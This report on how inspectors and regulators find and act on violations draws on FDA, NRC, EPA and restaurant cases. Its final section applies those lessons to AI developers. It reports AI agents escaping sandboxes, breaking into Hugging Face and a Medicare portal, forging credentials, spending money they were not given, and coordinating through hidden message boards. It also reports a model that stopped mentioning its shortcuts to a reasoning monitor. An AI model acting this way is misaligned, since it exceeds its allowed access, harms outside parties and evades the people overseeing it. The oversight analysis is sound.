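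Whether the inspected organisation can choose, dismiss or refuse to pay its inspector may matter more than where the money comes from. American nuclear power plants, for example, pay fees that cover most of the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they cannot choose a different regulator.

### The same agency, different results

Official inspectors also differ in how often they find problems. In June 2024 the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2024) wrote to the FDA about its drug inspections in India and China over the previous decade. The committee looked only at inspectors who had done at least ten inspections in either country. Sixteen of them found problems in every inspection they did in India, more than 325 in total. Two others found none in 24. Another inspector found no problems in 20 of 23 inspections in China, but found problems in almost half of their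 inspections in the US.

The committee used three inspectors with a reputation for thoroughness as a benchmark. They reported no problems in at most 9.5% of their inspections in India and at most 11.4% in China.

Chance can explain the sixteen inspectors who always found problems more easily than the two who never did. The sixteen averaged about 20 inspections each. If 90% of Indian plants have a problem that any competent inspector would find, about one inspector in eight would find problems in 20 inspections in a row by luck (0.9^20 = 12%). The two had about 12 inspections each. Even if half of all plants were faultless, an inspector would see 12 faultless plants in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts (0.5^12). Either these two went to unusually good plants or they reported less than others would have.

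Inspectors who report fewer problems may well have gone to better plants. The FDA makes some visits to investigate a complaint or a suspected fault, and GAO reports that these are more likely to turn up deficiencies than other visits. An inspector who mostly follows up complaints will therefore list many more problems than one who mostly makes routine visits. Inspectors may also disagree about small faults, with one recording a fault that another only mentions to the manager.

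The committee thought the spread reflected at least vast differences in skill and thoroughness. It also said it was seriously considering whether bribery or fraud explained some of the variation, since journalists had reported that foreign manufacturers had tried to bribe inspectors. It offered no evidence that any of the inspectors it counted took a bribe.

The inspector with the unusually clean record in China evidently could find problems at home. Weeks of notice and an interpreter supplied by the plant might explain part of the difference between the two records, but the three thorough inspectors found problems in roughly nine out of ten Chinese inspections. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked the FDA for the full records of inspectors with unusually clean results.

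Those records may show what an inspector looked at, but not what they missed. The FDA could learn more by randomly assigning inspectors to routine visits, so that each would see a similar mix of plants. It could also send a second inspector within a few weeks to recheck a random sample of plants that received clean reports.

### Tired inspectors and handheld checklists

What inspectors report also depends on when they visit and where they have just been. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibáñez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited more violations after visiting an establishment that had done badly or had got worse since its last inspection. They cited fewer as the day went on and when an inspection might keep them past their usual finishing time. Ibáñez and Toffel estimated that addressing these effects could lead inspectors to detect 11%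 more violations.

Agencies can do some of this cheaply. They can schedule the riskiest sites first and leave time at the end of the day for an inspection that runs late. They can also vary the order between rounds, so that the same restaurant isn't always inspected late in the day, when the inspector is tired.

Florida's restaurant inspectors recorded about 11% more violations once they had handheld computers that reminded them what to check, according to Jin and Lee's earlier study. But according to OPPAGA's *Division of Hotels and Restaurants Improves Operations But Not Meeting Inspection Goals* (2005), a review by the Florida legislature's policy analysis office, problems introducing the computers were among the main reasons the state was missing its legal targets for inspections, along with staff cuts and new field procedures. If a checklist raises detection per visit by a tenth but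 also cuts the number of visits by a tenth, inspectors find about as many violations as before.

### Losing the people who know where to look

The FDA has had trouble keeping experienced inspectors. GAO found that vacancies among the FDA's drug investigators doubled from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. The largest group, with about 230 posts, hired 105 people and lost 105 from October 2021 onwards. Most of those who left moved to other jobs within the FDA.

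By May 2024, about 63% of the FDA's drug investigators had joined within the previous five years. A recruit typically needs two or three years of experience before inspecting a foreign plant alone, and senior colleagues do fewer inspections while they train newcomers. This helps explain why the agency did 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019.

GAO has figures on how many inspections the FDA lost, but not on whether newer investigators miss more. The factory audits suggest they do. But Short and colleagues cite research in which new government inspectors applied the rules strictly and wrote up every small fault, because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones mattered. An inexperienced workforce could therefore produce long lists of minor violations and still overlook a forged test record.

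FDA officials named travel as the biggest reason investigators leave. Investigators spend between 25% and 75% of their time away from home, and one spent 41 hours travelling to a Monday inspection in China. An investigator on a three-week trip to three plants may have to hand in the first report before flying home. Pay also matters, but at least 42% of the investigators who moved to other FDA centres accepted the same salary.

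The FDA has raised salaries and improved training, but it had no full plan to reduce travel or workload, because either change would mean fewer inspections in the short term. GAO replied that the agency was already losing inspections because people were leaving, and recommended that it make such a plan.

### Inspectors who never leave

A resident inspector works permanently at the site. The NRC began stationing inspectors at American nuclear power plants in the late 1970s, and its policy has been to keep at least two at each site. They have an office at the plant, usually live nearby and can go almost anywhere without an escort. Federal rules forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived, as guards at the Upper Big Branch mine did by radio.

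A resident inspector can see things that a visitor rarely does, such as how one shift hands over to the next, how managers decide which repairs to postpone, and whether a valve logged as fixed on Friday still leaks on Monday. A nursing home can make a special effort for a five-day inspection, but a plant can hardly keep one up for the years that a resident inspector is there.

Even so, residents see only part of the work. A reactor runs for 168 hours a week, and two inspectors who each work 40 hours cover less than half of that, even if their shifts never overlap. If they always arrive at eight and leave at five, the night shift can predict when nobody will be watching. The inspectors therefore need to work some nights and weekends too.

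The main worry about permanent inspectors is that they will come to side with the site's staff. They eat in the same canteen, their children may go to the same school, and they may one day want a job at the site. Even honest inspectors can become less observant. They tend to look where they have found problems before, and may stop noticing a puddle that has been there since they arrived.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After adjusting for differences in how strict inspectors were, it found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit, probably because people pay more attention the first time. The effect in the factory audits was smaller, about 4%, perhaps because teams with a returning auditor often included newcomers too.

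These results support rotating inspectors who make short, repeated visits. They are weaker evidence for rotating resident inspectors, because an inspector can learn the layout of a kitchen in an hour but needs months or years to understand a reactor, and frequent moves would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who might need assignments of more than a year because it takes time to learn a client's books. The NRC has limited its resident inspectors to seven years at one site, and it also sends specialist teams from its regional offices. No experiment has tested whether seven years is better than three or ten.

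Inspectors stationed permanently at a site can also fail without any sign of favouritism. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining still held in the pressurised water. The damage had built up over several years, while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant.

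Nobody could reach the lid while the reactor was running, but there were signs of trouble elsewhere. Filters in the reactor building kept clogging with rust and boric acid, so staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. NRC inspectors at the plant knew about the filters but did not trace the rust to the lid. By 2001, specialists in the agency's offices knew that similar reactors had developed cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, which is how the acid got out at Davis-Besse.

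## What happens after a violation is found

By autumn 2001, the NRC thought the Davis-Besse reactor might have the same cracks as similar plants, and it drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year. The company wanted to wait until it next refuelled. They agreed on 16 February 2002, and workers found the hole in the lid a few weeks after the shutdown. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

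Inspectors achieve little if their agency does not act on what they find. Most agencies act by escalation, which means raising scrutiny or penalties step by step when violations are serious, repeated or left uncorrected. For the restaurant whose fridge reads 9 °C, the steps might be:

| Step | What happens to the restaurant |
|---|---|
| Advice | The inspector explains why 9 °C is dangerous and how to reset the thermostat |
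| Order to correct | The inspector gives the owner a written deadline for repairing the fridge |
| Revisit | An inspector returns after the deadline and measures the temperature again |
| Fine | The regulator charges the owner because the fridge is still warm |
| Closer scrutiny | Inspectors come every two months instead of once a year, and the next fine is higher |
| Suspension | The regulator closes the kitchen until the fridge works |

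Until somebody revisits, the regulator has only the owner's word that the fridge is cold.

Regulators can skip the lesser penalties. In Las Vegas, inspectors close a restaurant at once if they find an imminent health hazard. For lesser faults, Makofske writes that each failure raises the penalty for the next. A restaurant that commits the same critical or major violation at two inspections in a row drops one extra letter grade. If a restaurant with a B gets more than 10 demerits when inspectors return, it drops to a C. If it already has a C, the district closes and fines it.

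### Starting gently with severe penalties in reserve

The best-known argument for escalation comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Regulators and academics had long disagreed about whether companies obey the law only under threat or respond better to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that both threats and persuasion can work, sometimes in the same company. A manager may fix one fault because it is the right thing to do and ignore another because the repair is expensive.

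A regulator who only persuades will be exploited by companies that care only about money. But Braithwaite argued in an earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, that constant punishment alienates managers who want to comply and encourages companies to share ways of resisting the regulator in court. It is also expensive, and a very punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines.

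Their solution is an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, then moves up through warning letters, fines and criminal prosecution to the loss of a licence. It takes each step only when the gentler one has failed, and moves back down when the company cooperates. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains why this should appeal to both kinds of manager. Those who calculate will see that resisting leaves them worse off than complying, and those who want to do right will accept a penalty more readily if the regulator tried talking first.

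Braithwaite also drew on the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated game. Scholz recommended tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. Suppose compliance costs a company 2 units a year, cheating a trusting regulator costs nothing, and cheating a strict one costs 5 in fines and legal fees. Over ten years, an honest company pays 20. One that always cheats pays nothing in the first year and 5 in each of the other nine, or 45 in total. But the company has no reason to comply if it expects to deal with the regulator only once, or if the regulator never notices the cheating.

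The middle steps are important because regulators rarely use a drastic penalty. Braithwaite gives the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. It could hardly do so over a minor breach, and the station knows this. An agency with several smaller penalties can make a threat that the station believes. (The EU AI Act likewise gives the Commission several measures, including fines and interim measures.)

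Braithwaite suggested that a very severe penalty at the top still helps because it pressures companies to settle matters at the bottom. He and his colleagues studied 96 Australian regulators and identified a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank, but hardly ever used them. He acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved better results. A regulator that never punishes anyone may have very persuasive threats, or it may be too close to the companies it oversees. Parker notes that critics see negotiations between regulators and companies as an opportunity for corruption and capture. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part for this reason.

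### Does the pyramid work?

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how companies perceived a regulator's reactions to them during investigations. They found little evidence that the regulator followed tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found a small amount of evidence that companies behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A version of responsive regulation based on restorative justice had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.

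Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reviewed 30 articles covering 24 cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the results were mixed, there was no difference, or the outcome depended on how officials applied the approach.

This tally is weak evidence for either side. Half of the successes were reported without figures, so a large improvement counts the same as a slight one. Many studies began within five years of the change, which may be too soon to see its full effect.

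The approach is also hard for inspectors to carry out, because they must recognise what kind of company they are dealing with and choose the right response, and the company must understand what they are doing. Mascini and van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, examined these assumptions through observations, interviews and a survey. *Regulatory Frontlines*, which reviewed the literature, found that companies tend to see regulators as harsher than the regulators intend, and that untrained inspectors may treat similar companies differently. A regulator that wants to escalate should therefore publish the steps, so that companies do not mistake a second warning for a personal grudge.

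### High priority violators

American air-pollution enforcement provides a larger test of the theory's claim that penalties should depend on a company's record. *Escalation of Scrutiny*, by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, opens with the example of a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a closed valve caused a leak, and the refinery became a "high priority violator", a status the EPA uses for serious or repeated violations. Because of this status, a smaller release the next year brought twice the usual fine. The status ended in 2013, after the refinery made two investments in pollution control.

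Plants classed as high priority violators get more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing their violations. They keep that status until they resolve every violation, including minor ones. Blundell and colleagues tracked 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. Most never had a violation on record, and only 4.2% were ever high priority violators.

| Per plant, per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
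|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of a pollution-control investment | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

Plants with worse problems have more to fix, so the last column does not prove that tougher treatment causes investment. The researchers therefore built a model in which a plant with violations decides each quarter whether to invest, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and other trouble it expects if it waits.

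The researchers could not observe what investment cost each plant, so they inferred it from behaviour. If two plants have the same record and expected penalties but one invests far more often, the model attributes the difference to their costs. The researchers then found the mix of plant types that best reproduces the data. Six types account for nearly 98% of plants. For the largest type, 44% of plants, an investment is as costly as a fine of about $450,000. For the next largest, 17%, the equivalent fine is about $218,000, and these plants also dislike high priority status much more.

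The EPA is not allowed to vary its fines according to what it thinks compliance costs a plant. Escalating penalties partly solves this problem, because plants that can fix their violations cheaply have reason to do so while penalties are low, and the others wait until penalties rise.

A rough calculation shows how much the status changes the incentive. In the version of the model that treats all plants alike, an investment is equivalent to a $480,000 fine, and high priority status itself costs a plant as much as a $10,900 fine each quarter, perhaps through damage to its reputation. Counting only these costs and the average fines, the investment pays for itself after:

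regular violator: 480,000 ÷ 610 ≈ 787 quarters, or nearly 200 years

high priority violator: 480,000 ÷ (8,050 + 10,900) ≈ 25 quarters, or about six years

The sums leave out the inconvenience of inspections and the risk that penalties will rise further. For a regular violator, that risk is probably the main reason to invest.

Blundell and colleagues (2020) then simulated what would happen if the EPA fined regular and high priority violators the same amount. According to the published version, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed constant. Keeping pollution at its current level would require 519% more in fines.

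These figures depend heavily on plants having different costs. The corresponding figures in a 2019 draft were 167% and 533%. In that draft, uniform fines increased the share of plants in high priority status from 1.3% to 30%, with a standard error of 12 points. When the model treated all plants as alike, the share rose only to 4.8%, and pollution damage rose by about 21%. Uniform fines spread over all violators are too low to make the plants with the highest costs comply.

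Escalating fines even more steeply would add little. In the draft's simulations, doubling the fines for high priority violators cut pollution damage by less than 3%. The simulations leave out small changes in daily operation, which the data did not record.

### Fines and press releases that other companies notice

A fine can also affect companies that did not receive it. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. They attributed this to the regulator's reputation, since plants that see a neighbour fined revise their estimate of their own risk.

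Suppose a state has 30 plants that together commit nine violations a year, spread evenly. If fining one plant cuts violations across the state by two-thirds, the fine prevents six violations a year. An evaluator who looked only at the fined plant would see its average fall from 0.3 violations a year to 0.1, and would credit the fine with preventing 0.2.

Fines may also affect plants that already comply. Blundell and colleagues cite a later study by Shimshack and Ward in which stricter enforcement led such plants to cut their emissions further below the limit. These plants may want a safety margin because their discharges vary from day to day.

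Publicizing violations can also improve compliance at other workplaces. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations, generally when the proposed penalties exceeded about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the OSHA targeting study, compared cases just above and just below the cutoff, which were similar except for the publicity. He found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

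Johnson's evidence suggested that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, so publicity may do less where workers have little bargaining power. The figure also applies to cases near the cutoff. Later releases may attract less attention if newspapers get used to them. Press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA needs inspectors to find the violations it publicises.

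Violations can become public without the regulator planning it. The EPA kept a watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests. Blundell and colleagues cite evidence that publishing the list increased pressure on those plants from local politicians and environmental groups.

### Companies that promise to police themselves

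Regulators cannot inspect everywhere, so some reward companies for finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports a study by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short of one such programme, run by the EPA. Plants that committed to police themselves had fewer accidents that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the researchers found strong evidence of these effects only among plants with clean records, not among those with a history of problems.

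In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) then examined when such promises lead to real changes at American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.

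A company that volunteers under threat of prosecution may mainly want to end the scrutiny, while one that volunteers without that pressure may already have been willing to improve. The study cannot fully separate these explanations from the effect of the threat itself, because companies chose whether to join. In either case, a regulator that reduces its visits after every promise will cut oversight most at the companies that still need it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

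A promise can also lead to little more than paperwork. Regulatory Frontlines describes companies that set up the systems and procedures the law requires but do not use them or have no employees who understand them. It concludes that monitoring does more than the threat of a big penalty to keep such companies alert.

### Findings that headquarters downgrades

Officials who may never have seen the site decide whether to escalate. The FDA puts the result of a drug inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means inspectors found nothing significant. Under "voluntary action indicated", the agency leaves the plant to correct its faults. "Official action indicated" means the faults are serious enough for the agency to act, for instance by sending a warning letter or stopping the plant's products at the border.

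GAO examined the FDA's foreign inspections from fiscal years 2018 to 2020, excluding those for new drug applications. Inspection staff recommended official action in 336 cases, and reviewers downgraded 137 of them (40.8%). The office in charge of inspections and the FDA's drug centre each made about half of the changes. Across all the foreign inspections, reviewers raised the classification in only 20 cases. FDA officials said this imbalance was unsurprising because recommendations for official action go through more reviews.

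The reviewers often had good reasons for changing a classification. The inspection office analyzed its own changes to foreign classifications in 2019 and 2020. It attributed 54% of them to adequate corrections that the plant had made or proposed, and another 23% to evidence that did not link the faults to products for the American market or to a risk for patients. Inspectors can overstate a case, and a plant that repairs its equipment promptly may not need a warning letter.

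But a proposed correction is only a written statement, sometimes from a plant that falsified its records. GAO had already reported in 1998 that the FDA often downgraded findings from foreign inspections and was then less likely to return to check whether the plant had fixed the problem.

The FDA now requires reviewers to explain each downgrade in a memo that inspectors can read, and it looks for trends in the reasons. This makes the decisions easier to check, but the memos can't establish whether a downgrade was right. To test that, the FDA could reinspect a random sample of downgraded plants within a few months. If most had corrected their faults, the reviewers' trust would look justified.

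### Penalties that regulators hesitate to use

The regulator may also fear the consequences of a penalty. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce told the FDA it was concerned that fear of drug shortages was making the agency more lenient with plants in the Asia Pacific region. It noted that 15.9% of inspections prompted by a specific concern led to a warning letter in 2019, but only 4.4% did in 2023. The share classified as needing official action fell from 39.7% to 17.8%. These figures are consistent with the committee's concern but don't prove it, because the FDA may have investigated different problems in the two years.

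One case the committee raised shows the danger. By November 2022 the FDA knew of repeated quality failures at a plant in Ahmedabad, India, run by Intas Pharmaceuticals. The plant was one of only five making the finished chemotherapy drugs carboplatin and cisplatin for the American market. Intas stopped production there in June 2023, and the FDA learned of it only afterwards. An official who closes such a plant can expect immediate complaints from cancer patients and their doctors, while the harm from a badly made drug may never be traced to the factory.

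A company that knows it is hard to replace can expect gentler treatment, like Braithwaite's television station. The regulator needs a penalty it is willing to use that is harsher than a letter but milder than closure. It could, for example, let the plant sell only batches that an independent laboratory has tested at the plant's expense. It could also look for other suppliers before a crisis, so that closing the plant becomes a realistic option.

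Some penalties are too small to matter. Blundell and colleagues point out that bankruptcy law, political pressure and legal caps limit what the EPA can charge. In their simulation, fines equal to the full extra damage that violators' pollution causes reduced pollution damage by about 13%. But those fines were 182 times higher than the actual ones, and no agency is likely to be able to charge that much. Where a regulator cannot raise its fines, publicity and extra visits may be the only ways to increase the consequences of a violation.

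### Two equally dirty restaurants

Escalation depends on a site's record, which depends partly on how much warning the site had. For example, two restaurants in a Las Vegas casino might each have three critical violations. The inspector reaches one first and records all three, so it gets 15 demerits and a B. The other hears that an inspector is in the building and fixes one violation before its inspection, so it gets 10 demerits and an A.

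The district must then reinspect the first restaurant soon and may lower its grade again or eventually close it, while the second waits for its next routine visit. Each further step falls on the restaurant that had less warning, even though it is no worse an offender. The district could limit this by giving more weight to violations found on true surprise visits when it compares sites.

A preference for easy cases can also distort escalation. Regulatory Frontlines notes that officials may pursue simple violations because complicated ones take longer and carry a greater risk of mistakes. A small firm with a missing form may then face tougher sanctions sooner than a large firm with a hidden and dangerous fault.

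### Whether threats destroy candour

A common objection to tough enforcement is that people stop talking to inspectors who may punish them, and inspectors then lose their best source of information about how a site runs on ordinary days. Regulatory Frontlines cites evidence that a formal style of enforcement can backfire beyond a certain point. It also quotes Mascini and van Wijk's warning of a "vicious circle of antagonism", in which harsh treatment makes sceptical companies even more sceptical.

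There is less evidence that being friendly is enough. Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues (2018) tested whether support from a regulator improved the quality of the information companies reported to it. They found no average effect, although the effect varied with companies' time horizons. Regulatory Frontlines adds that where the rule of law is weak, companies may take a gentle regulator for a weak one, and the regulator may need to be strict early.

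The objection is strongest when the penalty is the same whether a company reports a violation or hides it. Suppose a company discovers a violation that carries a $100,000 fine, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it. Hiding it costs the company $30,000 on average. If reporting it brings the full fine, the company will keep quiet. If the regulator cuts the fine to $20,000 for companies that come forward, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding.

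But if inspections are so rare that the chance of detection falls to 10%, concealment costs only $10,000 on average, and the company will hide the violation despite the discount. The regulator would then have to cut the fine for reported violations below $10,000, raise the fine for concealed ones above $200,000, or inspect more often.

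## Where written and actual practice can differ at AI developers

Since 2025, some AI developers have published failures of their own that no inspector had found. Few inspectors yet have the right to examine these companies. The published accounts are the best evidence so far of how a developer's practice can differ from what its documents say, although they cover only the failures that the companies noticed and chose to disclose.

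### What developers put in writing

A developer makes its main safety commitments in a safety framework, a published statement of the risks it tests for and the safeguards it promises. When it releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and what they found. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company ran the tests its framework required and, partly because of the results, released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4.

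These documents can be long. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Some documents go to regulators. For example, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send safety reports on their most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act for such models. Incident reports are written after the event and describe what went wrong.

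Many of the claims concern agents, which are models that act on a computer, for instance by running code or visiting websites. Others concern model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

| What a developer may write | How practice can differ |
|---|---|
| We tested the model for dangerous abilities before release | The tests ran on an earlier version |
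| Our safeguards stop agents from doing harm | Customers get the safeguards, but staff run stronger models without them |
| We monitor what our agents do | The monitors skip some kinds of work, or the agents' notes leave things out |
| Only a few employees can reach the model weights | Old passwords and automated accounts still open the same files |
| We report serious incidents promptly | One team knows, but the people who would report the incident do not |

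### Which version the tests cover

Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a system card, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google replied that the model had been tested before release. When the card appeared, a critic quoted by Fortune warned that a model can behave very differently after further training. A card is therefore of limited use unless it identifies the exact version the company tested.

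A developer can also decide that a model needs no report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model", although it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier GPT-4o.

Anyone could notice that these documents were missing. It is much harder to notice a complete card that describes tests on the wrong version.

### Safeguards that customers had and the laboratory lacked

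In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, required agents to break into software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model from affecting the outside world. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service for downloading software packages. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, and they left messages there for one another.

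OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It also ran the tests without the instructions, filters and automatic reviews that it used to protect customers.

OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the ones it had in July might have done worse.

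An inspector who examined ChatGPT that summer could have found every safeguard working and still missed the problem, which was outside ChatGPT. Nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha similarly checked the declared facilities while undeclared work went on nearby.

The warning signs also did not reach the people who needed to see them. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the package service, but the leaders who handled the resulting security incident did not know about the message board. Their team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

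During the incident, agents forged administrator credentials and took control of a research cluster, so a list of authorised employees would not have shown everything that could gain access. OpenAI has since tightened access to its model weights. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

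A company can follow all these rules and still overlook an incident. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's monitoring of agents can both miss problems and flag legitimate work.

### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only if the model writes down what it is doing. If developers penalise a model in training for writing about cheating, it may stop writing about it and continue to cheat.

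Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that in one training run at Google, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's longer report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

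If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

mentioned in the reasoning: 100 × 88.8% ≈ 89 at the start, 126 × 63.6% ≈ 80 at the end

not mentioned: 100 × 11.2% ≈ 11 at the start, 126 × 36.4% ≈ 46 at the end

A monitor that caught only the mentioned shortcuts would show a 10% improvement even though cheating had risen by 25%. Violation counts have the same problem when they fall because inspectors have started to miss more violations.

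Google says the run was small and not part of any production model. It compared the run with a similar one in which the scoring no longer covered the model's reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that second run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the first. Google presented the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode also shows that a company that intends to follow this rule can break it through a configuration mistake, which an inspector could find only by checking what was scored in each training run.

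### Eighty-four days in Australia

Incident reporting can fail because a company doesn't notice an incident, or because it notices and tells nobody. Both happened after an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials.

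The breach took place on 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching old training and test runs in response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The company took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said the second delay occurred because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

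The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and nobody began to assess the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

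Other agents behaved similarly that June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The automated grader marked some of its answers correct despite how it got the data. Another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

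### The gaps that nobody has reported

Most of these incidents became public because the company disclosed them. The exceptions show what outsiders are able to find.

| Gap | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro had no system card | Spring 2025 | Journalists noticed |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to coordinate | May 2026 | Two outside researchers found about 15,000 edits |
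| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, then OpenAI traced it to its models |
| An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI told the agency, and the government announced it |
| An OpenAI agent spent cryptocurrency without permission | June 2026 | OpenAI published a report |
| Google's training penalty reached the written reasoning | Disclosed October 2026 | Google published a report |

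*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researchers found the German edits by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew about the activity and had not disclosed it. Hugging Face could detect the break-in because it happened on its own servers. Outsiders mostly find what a company's agents leave on other people's systems, or what is missing from its website. A skipped test, a disabled monitor or a copied file of weights may leave no trace outside the company, so these gaps are the most likely to remain unknown.

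The number of incidents a company publishes is a product, like a count of violations:

incidents published = incidents that occurred × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose one company has 20 incidents, notices 18 and publishes all 18, while another has 40, notices 10 and publishes 5. A reader who compared the two published lists would think the second company was more than three times as safe, though it had twice as many incidents.

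OpenAI's own list shows how much the discovery of incidents depends on looking for them. By mid-October it contained 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, which the company had taken months to discover or disclose. It had learned of three of the four incidents it added that week only in August or September. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reported that the chief executive promised further disclosures, none as severe as those already public.

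Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That is reassuring, but Anthropic did the search itself, and the finding covers only one country's government. An outsider could test the finding by independently searching a sample of the same transcripts, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with auditors' readings.

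The rules for disclosure are also unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including who must report, which incidents count, whether anyone enforces the duty and what happens after a report. A company that runs its own disclosure page decides nearly all of these itself. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem after reports about its agents' activity on the web, writing that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

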